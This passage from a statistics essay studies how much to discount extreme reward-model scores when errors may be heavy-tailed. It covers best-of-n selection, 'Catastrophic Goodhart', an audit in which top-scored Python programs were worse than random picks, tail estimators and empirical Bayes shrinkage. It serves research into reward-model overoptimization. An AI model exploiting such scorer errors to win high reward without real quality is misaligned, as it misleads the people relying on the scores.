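The two situations produce the same distribution of scores, so a programmer could collect a million scores, measure their tail precisely and still not know whether a program that scores 8 is brilliant or ordinary.

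The usual summary statistics are of little help here because, as Andrade and O'Hagan explain, variances determine how much weight each source of information receives when the sources roughly agree, but when they conflict, the weights depend on how fast the tails fall. O'Hagan measures this with *credence*, the exponent of the tail's power law, so a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom has a credence of 4 and a normal distribution has infinite credence. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression (2021)* extends the theory to regression models and states a related aim, that without a conflict, heavy-tailed priors should give similar answers to the light-tailed priors they replace. Likewise, in the example with wild errors, a score of 2 is worth 1.00 with or without them.

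When independent measurements agree, their credences add up. Suppose the prior for quality is a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a credence of 6, and each scorer's errors have a credence of 4. If one scorer gives a program an extreme score, the estimate of its quality stays close to the prior. If two independent scorers give it the same extreme score, their combined credence is 8, so the estimate follows the scores instead. However many such scorers agreed, a normal prior would still override their score if it were extreme enough. In practice, two reward models trained on similar data will make some of the same mistakes, so their combined credence should be lower than this sum.

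Laplace errors again fall in the middle. Andrade and O'Hagan cite a 1992 result by Luis Pericchi and Adrian Smith that an outlier's influence under such errors is limited but never disappears, however extreme the outlier becomes. If quality is normal with variance 1 and the errors are Laplace with variance 1, the expected quality of a program levels off at 1.41 as its score grows. For high scores, the discount is therefore about the score minus 1.41.

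Extreme scores are harder to neutralize when estimating a spread than when estimating a single program's quality. Andrade and O'Hagan estimated a standard deviation from the measurements 1, 2, 2, 4 and a fifth value that they gradually increased. The estimate grew without limit under a normal model. Under a Student-t model with 4 degrees of freedom, it leveled off at 4.76, still above the 2.69 obtained without the fifth value. Similarly, when a programmer estimates the spread of quality from a batch of scores, one absurd score could make the programs seem more varied than they are, even under a heavy-tailed model.

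The theory covers fairly simple models. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that its results do not begin to address the complexity of the models that Bayesian statisticians routinely use. The tails are also hard to choose. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), writing about clinical trials, point out that people may know a lot about a prior's center and spread but very little about its tails. The same is true of a reward model's errors, and the tails determine the discount when the score conflicts with the prior.

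### Selecting above a threshold

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a matching result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which studies AI training where a model learns to produce outputs that a flawed reward model scores highly. In part of the paper, they analyze a simpler process that keeps only candidates scoring above a threshold, and examine how the average true quality of those candidates changes as the threshold rises.

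One of their theorems assumes that the error is independent of quality and *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If two independent errors come from the same subexponential distribution, the chance that their sum exceeds some very high level is about twice the chance that a particular one of them does, because a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. The theorem also requires the tail of quality at a high level t to be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Normal quality with Student-t errors satisfies this, and so does Student-t quality with 5 degrees of freedom when the errors are Student-t with 3.

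Under these conditions, the average quality of the surviving candidates returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. Almost all candidates that pass a very high threshold have moderate quality and an enormous error, because that combination, though rare, is more common than large quality with a large error or enormous quality with a moderate error. And because the tail of the error is so flat, an ordinary program of quality 1 is barely more likely to pass than one of quality 0. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

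They prove the opposite for errors with sufficiently light tails. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t as t grows, and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality grows without limit. Normal errors meet the tail condition, but Laplace errors don't, because the ratio of the two chances stays constant.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to average quality, which is the worst that selection by score can do when errors are independent of quality. Among candidates with a given error x, those that pass the threshold t have quality above t − x, and the average quality of candidates above a cutoff is never below the average of all candidates. This holds for every value of x, so it holds for all the selected candidates together. The same argument covers best-of-n, with the highest score among the other candidates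 as the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. A reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar programs, and these may also differ in quality from the rest. The guarantee can fail even if the error averages zero at each level of quality. Suppose a program of quality −10 scores either 100 or −120 with equal probability. Its score is right on average, but if programs of quality 100 are much rarer, a score of 100 nearly always belongs to a bad program.

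### Normal errors of unequal size

Heavy tails can arise even if every error is normally distributed. Suppose each program's error has its own standard deviation, which is small for familiar programs and large for strange ones. A programmer who knew these standard deviations would shrink each score by its own factor, as with candidates A and B earlier. Otherwise, the programmer has to treat the errors as draws from a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions, which produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution with the same variance. The Student-t distribution arises in this way if the variances follow a particular distribution.

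The example with wild errors is the simplest case. Programs have either ordinary or wild errors, and within each group a higher score always means higher expected quality. The reversal occurs only when the two groups are mixed, because a higher score makes it more likely that the program belongs to the group whose scores are poor evidence of quality. At a score of 6, a program's expected quality is 3.00 if its error is ordinary and 0.06 if it is wild, and nine out of ten such programs have wild errors. Information that separates the groups is therefore very valuable. If the programmer could establish that the reward model is as reliable on this program as on most others, the program's expected quality would rise from 0.34 to 3.00.

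In that example the size of the error is unrelated to quality. If worse programs have larger errors, selection can do harm. Suppose again that half of all programs work (quality 1) and half fail (quality 0). Scoring errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for working programs and 2 for failing programs.

| Score | Chance that the program works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
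| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.07% |

A program that scores 4 is much less likely to work than one picked at random, even though working programs score higher on average and both error distributions are unbiased and have light tails. This is because a failing program needs an error of only two of its standard deviations to score 4, while a working program needs an error of three of its own.

Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern is general for normal errors. If one level of quality has a larger error variance than all the others, then expected quality approaches that level as the score grows. The logarithm of the density of a score s, for a candidate of quality q whose error has standard deviation σ(q), is

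−(s − q)²/2σ(q)² − log σ(q), plus a constant.

Expanding the square gives a term −s²/2σ(q)², in which quality matters only through the size of the error. Quality also appears directly in sq/σ(q)², which grows linearly with s, and in −q²/2σ(q)², which does not change with s. At high enough scores the s² term dominates, so the candidates with the largest error variance win whether they are good or bad. If every candidate has the same error variance, the s² term is the same for all of them and the best candidates win. More generally, an extreme score favors candidates with the heaviest error tail first, then those with the largest error variance, and then those with the highest quality.

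Gui and colleagues also simulated candidates whose quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged 0, with larger scoring errors for worse candidates. In four of six settings, the winner's quality eventually fell as the pool grew toward 512 candidates, and in the worst setting it ended below that of a random pick. In one of those four, the scorer still ranked about 83% of candidate pairs correctly, so checking it on random pairs would not necessarily have revealed the danger.

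Making the scorer more accurate on the best programs but not on mediocre ones can make high scores less valuable. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Then k is 0.2, and a score of 6 is worth 1.2. Now suppose the scorer becomes perfect for every program whose quality is above 1 or below −1 and stays the same for the rest. A score of 6 is now worth only 0.38. Programs of quality 6 are so rare that nearly every score of 6 comes from a mediocre program with a large error, and good programs no longer reach 6 through error. As the score grows further, its value approaches 1, the highest quality that the scorer still gets wrong, whereas before the improvement it grew without limit.

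The same reversal appears in research on why people and companies succeed. *A normative theory of luck* compares several models of how success relates to merit. In James March's 1977 and 1991 models, expected merit probably levels off beyond some level of performance, much as it does with Laplace errors. In Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, exceptional success can indicate lower merit. In some settings, early success strongly reinforces later success, so a lucky start can outweigh ability. Outcomes in these settings are more extreme and depend less on merit, and the very top performers are likely to come from them. People with less spectacular results may therefore be better to hire or imitate.

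Repeated selection can have the same problem. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens study a simple model in which performance in each period is a person's skill plus an error, and low performers drop out. They show that the average skill of the survivors may rise at first and later fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

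## Finding out where the heavy tail lies

A program that scores 6 has an expected quality of 0.34 if one scoring error in a hundred is extreme, and 5.66 if one program in a hundred is exceptional. Both cases produce the same distribution of scores, so collecting more scores cannot show which one applies.

The two values always add up to the score, because the cases differ only in whether quality or error has the rare large values. A programmer who thinks the two cases are equally likely should therefore value this program at half its score, or 3.00. A better estimate requires another kind of evidence, such as a second score for the same program or a *gold label*, a trusted measurement of its true quality.

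Scores alone are more useful when they show no heavy tail. Suppose errors are independent of quality and half of all programs have a quality above 0. A program with an error above t and a quality above 0 must score above t, so at least half of the errors above t produce scores above t. Errors above t are therefore at most twice as common as scores above t, so if the scores have no heavy upper tail, the errors have none either. Kwa and colleagues point out an exception, which they consider unusual, in which quality and error both have heavy tails but the scores do not. This would require large errors to cancel large differences in quality.

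### Scoring a program twice

A second score for the program that scored 6, with an error independent of the first, is usually enough to tell whether the cause was wild errors or exceptional programs. If it was wild errors, the second score averages 0.34 and exceeds 4 only about 2.5% of the time, compared with an average of 5.66 and about 85% of the time if it was exceptional programs.

Independent errors are hard to get, though. Running the same reward model again usually repeats its mistakes, and rewording the prompt or switching to another model removes only some of them. If an error repeats in every score, comparing the scores won't distinguish it from quality.

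Rescoring a whole batch has the same weakness. If errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the share of score variance that comes from quality, which is 0.33 with wild errors and 0.67 with exceptional programs. But if half of the error variance carries over from one scoring to the next, wild errors also give a correlation of 0.67. The programmer would need to know how much of the error repeats, which they can't work out from the scores either.

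A low second score is more informative than a high one. If a program scores 6 and then 0, at least one of the scores contains a large error, and the programmer has good reason to distrust the 6. If it scores 6 twice, it may be excellent, or both scores may contain the same mistake.

### Labeling the highest scorers

Gold labels avoid this difficulty because they measure the true quality of high-scoring programs directly. When quality is a number, even one label can provide a lot of evidence about where the heavy tail lies. A program that scored 6 most likely has a true quality near 0 if the scoring error has the heavy tail, and near 6 if quality does.

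Pass/fail labels carry less information, so the programmer needs several. In the example where half of all programs work, a program that scores 6 works 99.6% of the time with normal errors and 66% of the time with Student-t errors. If ten programs with scores near 6 all work, Student-t errors are an unlikely explanation, because with them all ten would work only 1.6% of the time.

The labels should go to the highest-scoring programs. In the example with wild errors, only about 0.28% of programs score above 6, so a programmer who labeled programs at random would need about 3,600 labels to get ten from that range. Scoring 3,600 programs and labeling only the top ten gives the same information with far less work.

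Known bad candidates are useful too, and Gui and colleagues recommend making a *log-survival plot* of these candidates' scores. For each score t, the programmer calculates the fraction of bad candidates that score above t and plots its logarithm against t. If all the bad candidates have the same quality, their scores differ only by their errors, so the plot shows the tail of the error. The curve keeps getting steeper with normal errors, becomes a straight line with Laplace errors, and flattens out with heavy-tailed errors. The steepness at the far end is λ, which determines what an extreme score is worth.

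Suppose all the failing programs have quality 0. With normal errors, about 1 in 31,600 would score above 4 and 1 in a billion above 6. If one error in a hundred is wild, these rates rise to 1 in 288 and 1 in 365. Detecting this difference takes many failing programs. Even with the wild errors, a collection of 500 would contain fewer than two scores above 4 on average, and about one such collection in six would contain none.

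The plot also assumes that good and bad candidates have the same error distribution. If they don't, the programmer has to compare their scores separately. For pass/fail quality, Bayes' rule gives

odds that a candidate with score s works = overall odds × (density of s among working candidates ÷ density of s among failing ones),

whatever the errors look like. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. As the pool grows, the group with the heavier upper tail wins. A heavy tail in the combined scores is therefore harmless, and even helpful, if it belongs to the correct answers.

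### The Hill estimator and its traps

The standard tool for measuring a tail is an estimator that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. It takes the k largest values in a sample, x₁ to x_k, and compares them with the next largest, x_{k+1}:

Hill estimate = (1/k) × [ln(x₁/x_{k+1}) + … + ln(x_k/x_{k+1})].

If the chance of exceeding t falls like t^−α, each logarithm averages 1/α, so the estimate approaches 1/α in large samples. The estimate should be about 0.33 for a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and 0 for a normal distribution.

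Estimates from small samples don't come close to these values. With 50 draws and k = 7, the estimate averages roughly 0.35 for the normal and 0.52 for the Student-t, and it typically varies by 0.1 to 0.2 from sample to sample, so a single estimate of 0.4 could easily come from either distribution. The estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is, which is usually arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 10 to every score brings all the ratios closer to 1 without changing the tail.

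A more basic problem is that people often apply the estimator to raw scores, and no estimate based on scores alone can distinguish large scoring errors from exceptional programs. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies it to raw scores, without labels, to decide how cautiously to select for each prompt. The paper converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and measures distances from the top, so a heavy tail in its usage means that many candidates score close to the maximum. Its estimates differed widely across 500 prompts, and the paper warns of high variance with fewer than 50 samples. Its selection rule did well in its experiments.

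Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, documents how easily such estimates go wrong even when the only goal is to describe the scores. Zhou compared the toxicity scores of text from four language models, using a related estimator of the same tail index. Detecting a difference Δ between two tail indices near zero, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, requires at least

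2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ Δ²

scores above the threshold in each sample. For a difference of 0.10 this is about 1,570 scores. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, each sample needs about 31,400 scores in total.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test showed no problem. But with 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

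The scale of the scores caused another false alarm. The toxicity classifier outputs a probability, which cannot exceed 1 and so cannot have a heavy upper tail, yet the estimated indices ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and refitted the top 1%, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. Even then, one pair of models appeared to differ with the threshold at the 97th percentile, but not at the other four thresholds. An analyst who tried only the 97th percentile would have reported a false difference.

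### From score ranks to best-of-n

The change of scale in Zhou's study made the tail look completely different without moving any text up or down the ranking. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so the shape of the score distribution can't by itself determine whether selection works. Gui and colleagues therefore replace each score with its quantile u, the fraction of candidates for the same prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the expected quality of a candidate at quantile u. Then

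expected quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du.

A candidate at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. With 100 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time.

A similar formula gives the value of one more candidate. The new candidate matters only if it beats the current winner, and then quality changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The gain is therefore

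∫₀¹ u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u),

where u^n is the chance that the current winner lies below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new candidate lies above it. The product peaks at u = n/(n + 1), so going from 99 candidates to 100 depends mostly on what Q does around the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q. If expected quality never falls as the quantile rises, drawing more candidates never hurts on average.

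In the example with wild errors, Q peaks at a score of 4.3, about the 99.5th percentile. The winner's expected quality peaks at about 1.33 with around 50 candidates, then falls to about 1.0 with 200 and 0.2 with 1,000. It peaks much earlier than the percentile might suggest because, with 50 candidates, the winner already comes from the top half percent of scores about one time in five, and expected quality there is mostly very low.

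### An audit of 65 reward models and tasks

The formula suggests a test that requires labels but no assumptions about the error. The *tail excess* is the average quality of the candidates that the reward model ranks highest minus the average quality of all candidates. If it is negative, the top-ranked candidates are worse on average than a random pick.

Gui and colleagues calculated the tail excess on PPE, a public dataset that has 32 answers to each prompt and records whether each answer is correct. Four language models wrote the answers. The prompts cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The study used 13 reward models on these five tasks, which gives 65 pairs of model and task. For each pair, the tail excess was the share of correct answers among the reward model's top four answers, minus the share among all 32.

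It was negative for six pairs, all of them on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems:

| Reward model | Chance of ranking a correct program above an incorrect one | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
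| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of these models the best n is 1, so a user would do better to take a random program than to select one by score. These four also rank incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not. They fail throughout the range of scores, so a user could detect the failure without studying the tail. Eurus-7B is the only model whose accuracy peaked at an n above 1 and then fell by a statistically clear amount, as in the wild-error example.

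The incorrect programs near the top were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were also more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a docstring, but less likely to include examples or assertions. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only correlations.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A user who switches generators should therefore repeat the audit. The generators and reward models in PPE date from around 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how common such failures are among current models.

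To test whether the audit leads to better decisions, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pair into two halves. They calculated the tail excess on one half. If the excess was negative, they capped n at the value that worked best on that half; otherwise, they kept n at 32. They measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure, which gave 130 tests.

A cap chosen on one half clearly improved accuracy on the other in only nine of the 130 tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on the science questions. The tail excess predicted these nine cases with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that 98.3% of the time, a case where the cap helped had a lower tail excess than a case where it didn't. Ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.972, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, had an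 AUC of 0.355, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs and 9.2 points across the six pairs in the table. The 9.2-point figure is probably a little too high, because the six pairs were the ones with negative tail excess on the full data, which included the prompts used to measure the gain. A softer rule, which picks at random but favors high-ranked candidates, raised accuracy by 0.68 points across all pairs and 9.2 points across the six.

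### A failure in mathematics and its confound

Gui and colleagues also tried to cause a tail failure deliberately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, and reward models scored the same answers with different inputs. The results for one of them, Tulu-3 8B, were:

| What the reward model received | Tail excess in the top 1% (percentage points) | Best n tested | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 256 (percentage points) |
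|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Masked question and answer | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Another problem's question and answer | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the loss of 6.0 points is statistically clear. The failure disappeared when the words "[Question omitted]" replaced the question, although the reward model still had no question to work with. A reward model therefore may not need the question to score extreme answers correctly.

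The answer-only test also presented the answer as the user's message, whereas the other tests presented it as the assistant's reply. This unfamiliar format may have caused the failure, either alone or together with the missing question. A small change in how a program formats its inputs could make the top of the ranking unreliable, so an audit should use exactly the format that will be used later.

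### Measurements of reward-model tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the score tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a Hill estimate of around 0.20 and one outlier that hinted at a heavy tail.

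Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the Llama model's ordinary output. They concluded that the tails were consistent with light-tailed error, but could not rule out higher scores among sequences they hadn't searched.

Starling also had the worst tail excess in the later audit. The two results are compatible because Kwa and colleagues measured how often extreme scores occur, on text unrelated to Python problems, while the audit measured whether high-scoring programs were correct. Kwa and colleagues had a similar discrepancy to explain. A 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that optimizing too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, which independent light-tailed errors should not cause. Kwa and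 colleagues prefer the explanation that errors depend on quality, so that the candidates with the largest errors tend to be bad.

Larger measurements since then support this explanation. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a language model and a problem from mathematics, formal proof or competitive programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance, with one reward model as the main exception. If both groups have normally distributed scores, a larger variance among incorrect answers means that best-of-n fails once n is large enough, even though both distributions have light tails. In about 11% of cases, the incorrect answers also had the higher average.

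A difference in variance can mislead when scores have a ceiling. In *UniScale* (2026), a verifier gave correct answers an average score of 0.88 (standard deviation 0.18) and incorrect answers an average of 0.60 (standard deviation 0.29). The correct answers varied less partly because many scored close to 1, the highest possible score. That is a good sign for best-of-n because correct answers are well represented among the top scores.

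Other measurements mostly describe typical scores. In *BEACON* (2025), a Nemotron reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers each looked roughly normal in aggregate, though individual prompts deviated. In *OptScale* (2025), verifier scores for most questions fit a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1. Scores can fit a distribution well in the middle and still contain a huge error once in a thousand scores. Even with 10,000 answers to one problem, the top 5% contains only 500 scores, about a third of what Zhou's formula requires to detect a difference of 0.10 in the tail index.

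### How far a pool of candidates can reach

No audit can see much further into the tail than the size of its pools. Suppose two reward models have the same curve Q except in the top fraction δ of scores. Best-of-n gives different results for them only if the winner comes from that top fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n. Gui and colleagues show that the two average results therefore differ by at most

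(highest quality − lowest quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)^n),

which is never more than nδ times the range of quality. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 3 percentage points, but it can change the accuracy of best-of-1,000 by as much as 63.

The example with wild errors would pass an audit with 32 candidates per prompt. The top four would be much better than average, and the winner's expected quality would still be rising, from about 1.18 with 16 candidates to 1.31 with 32. The programmer couldn't tell from these results that it falls to 0.2 with 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n curve measured up to some pool size, another curve matches it as closely as you like up to that size and later returns to the average quality of all candidates.

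Using more prompts makes the estimate of Q more precise but doesn't extend it beyond the top 1/32 of each prompt's candidates. Combining the scores from many prompts into one sample extends the estimate further, if a given score means the same thing on every prompt and the reward model makes large errors about equally often on all of them.

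## Estimating the discount from past candidates

Pooling scores from many past prompts is also the starting point of *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from many similar cases and then applies it to each of them. A programmer estimates the distribution of true quality from many scored programs, then uses it to compute each program's posterior mean. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide for internet companies. In an A/B test, a company shows a proposed change to a random group of users and compares them with other users. Large companies run thousands of these tests, so they can judge each new result against earlier ones.

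The past cases can be of different types. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2025) applies empirical Bayes to government spending, where policies for children have had higher returns than policies for adults. Moon gives each type of policy its own average and spread, and pools only the standardized differences from those averages to learn the shape of the distribution. A programmer could give date functions and sorting functions different averages and still use both to learn how common exceptional programs are.

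### Tweedie's formula

If scoring errors are normal with a known variance σ², the programmer can skip the step of estimating the prior. Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean directly from the distribution of scores:

posterior mean = s + σ² × (d/ds) log p(s),

where p(s) is the density of past scores at s. For scores well above the average, the density usually falls as s rises, so the second term is negative and the formula lowers the score. A steep fall calls for a large discount, because many slightly worse programs could have reached s through a lucky error.

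Suppose the error variance is 1 and the programmer has 100,000 past scores, of which 691 lie between 2.8 and 3.0 and 512 lie between 3.0 and 3.2. The logarithm of the count falls by 0.30 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is −1.5, and a program that scores 3 has an expected quality of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. These counts fit the earlier example, in which quality and error both have variance 1. The normal shrinkage formula gives the same answer, but here the programmer didn't have to assume that quality was normal.

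Geneticists use the formula when they measure the effects of many genetic variants and follow up on the largest. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a version that estimates the density by sorting the measurements into bins of equal width. This works well where each bin holds many measurements. In the example, only about one of the 100,000 programs would score above 6, so the slope there would have to come from a smooth curve fitted mostly to lower scores.

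The assumption of normal errors, which *SumVg* states for its genetic application, is more dangerous. Under this assumption, the formula treats any heavy tail in the scores as a heavy tail in quality. With an error variance of 1, the formula gives an estimated quality of 5.66 for a score of 6. That is correct if one program in a hundred is exceptional, but if one error in a hundred is wild, the correct estimate is 0.34. In the second case, entering the correct overall error variance of 1.99 lowers the formula's estimate only to 5.33.

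### When a few candidates are exceptional

Normal errors are a reasonable assumption for A/B tests because each measured effect is an average over many users. True effects may still have a heavy tail, and a single shrinkage factor can then make estimates for the very best candidates less accurate than their raw scores. For example, when one program in a hundred is exceptional, the overall variance of quality is 1.99 and the shrinkage factor k is about two-thirds. A program that scores 8 then gets an estimate of 5.32, but its expected quality is 7.92, which is much closer to the raw score. At a score of 2, the expected quality is 1.00, so the estimate of 1.33 is more accurate than the raw score.

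Mudd and colleagues simulated this problem at Meta. They drew true effects from Student-t distributions, added normal errors, and selected the experiments whose estimates were significant at the 5% level. A single normal shrinkage factor did well when the Student-t had many degrees of freedom, and so was nearly normal, but did worse than no shrinkage when it had few. Part of the loss probably came from a prior variance that was too small, because a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom has three times the variance of a normal distribution with the same scale. If the error variance equals the squared scale, someone who ignores this will use a shrinkage factor of k = 1/2. At 3 degrees of freedom, the squared error averaged over all candidates is then the same as with no shrinkage, and with fewer degrees of freedom it is larger.

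Their remedy, *hybrid shrinkage*, gives each case its own prior variance, which grows with the size of the estimate. With the prior centered at zero, a case with score s gets a prior variance of (s² + τ²)/4, where τ² comes from past experiments. The discount is then

4σ²s / (s² + τ² + 4σ²),

which shrinks toward zero as the score grows. With τ² and σ² both equal to 1, the two methods give:

| Score | Estimate with a single factor | Estimate with hybrid shrinkage |
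|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

In the simulations, hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates at every number of degrees of freedom, and it beat the single factor by a wide margin when the tail was heavy. It also did better when the prior had the wrong mean. It was less accurate than the single factor when the normal prior was exactly right, and it had a larger squared error, though less bias, when the simulated company selected on two correlated measures and corrected only one of them.

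Mudd and colleagues then tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. The average absolute difference from the repeat, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for the single factor and 1.012 for hybrid shrinkage. The single factor reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The single factor beat the raw estimates here, which suggests that Meta's real effects have lighter tails than the worst simulated ones, but it lowered the winners' estimates too much. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues report that the 90% intervals had 91% to 92% coverage for all three methods.

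Hybrid shrinkage trusts extreme scores, so it is the wrong tool for a reward model with wild errors.

A heavy tail in quality also affects how much testing each candidate should get. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas. The answer depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes. They noted in a 2018 draft that tests with small samples can detect successes that large. Experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed very fat tails, which favors testing many ideas on few users each.

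A rough calculation shows that testing more ideas with fewer users each raises the total gain only if the gains have a heavy enough tail. Suppose the chance that an idea's gain exceeds t falls like t^−α. If the company tests four times as many ideas with a quarter of the users each, the errors double, and so does the smallest gain it can reliably detect. The expected gain per idea from detectable successes is proportional to t^(1−α), so doubling the threshold multiplies it by 2^(1−α). With α = 2, each idea yields half as much, but there are four times as many ideas, so the total doubles. With α = 5, each idea yields a sixteenth as much, so the total falls to a quarter. The two strategies yield the same total at α = 3. The calculation also assumes that the errors have light tails, since otherwise most of the apparent large successes in small tests would be errors.

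### Regression on repeated scores

If each past candidate has been scored several times, the programmer can estimate the discount without knowing the distribution of the scoring error. Ignatiadis, Saha and colleagues (2019) develop the method in *Empirical Bayes mean estimation with nonparametric errors via order statistic regression*. It requires the errors in those scores to be independent and to average zero.

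With two scores per program, the programmer fits a curve that predicts the second score from the first. The second score is the program's quality plus a new error, and the new error averages zero whatever the first score was. Therefore

average second score given a first score of s = expected quality given a first score of s.

The curve is the posterior mean, and the programmer has assumed nothing about the shape of either distribution. In the wild-error example, a flexible curve would rise and then fall at high first scores. A straight line would miss the fall because it applies a single shrinkage factor to every score. Detecting the fall also takes a lot of data, since very few programs have first scores that high.

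With more than two scores per candidate, Ignatiadis and colleagues set one aside, sort the others from lowest to highest, and use regression to predict the score they set aside from the sorted list. They repeat this for each score and average the predictions. Sorting lets the regression estimate a weight for each rank. In simulations with ten scores per case and little prior information, the weights were nearly equal when errors were normal. When errors followed a Laplace distribution, most of the weight went to the middle scores. When errors were uniform, the weight was split evenly between the lowest and highest scores.

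They also tried Pareto errors with a tail index of 3, using 20 or 100 scores per case. Linear regression on the sorted scores was the most accurate method in every setting, ahead of the mean, the median and a maximum-likelihood estimate designed for the Pareto distribution.

Ignatiadis and colleagues took their real data from a Google experiment with more than 50,000 advertisers. Google had split the users into four random groups, so each advertiser had four measurements of how the experiment changed its cost per click. The researchers estimated the effects from one week of data and checked them against the six surrounding weeks. Compared with pooling the week's data, regression on the sorted measurements reduced the mean squared error by 64%, and regression on their average reduced it by 48%. For click-through rates, the reductions were closer, at 37% and 34%.

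A reward model that repeats its mistakes breaks the independence assumption, so the curve estimates quality plus the repeated part of the error. The method is better suited to scores that average many test cases. If a programmer tests each function on 400 randomly chosen dates, splitting the dates into four groups of 100 gives four scores with independent errors. A programmer who uses a reward model can instead predict a gold label from its score. Any error in the label should be unrelated to the reward model's error.

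### Intervals that allow for a wrong prior

A posterior mean also needs a margin of error, and the usual one depends on the prior's shape. Under the normal model, a 95% interval is the posterior mean ± 1.96 × √k × σ. For the date function that scored 95%, this is 67% ± 8.8 points. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that such intervals may contain the true value as little as 74% of the time if quality isn't normal.

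The worst case occurs when the scores contain almost no information. Every estimate is then close to the overall average, and the interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations of quality on each side. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to 26% (1/1.96²) of any distribution can lie that far from its mean.

Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual estimate and widen the interval. They use past cases to estimate the variance of quality and its kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values. They find the distribution with that variance and kurtosis for which the interval would miss most often, and widen the interval until it misses only 5% of the time even for that distribution.

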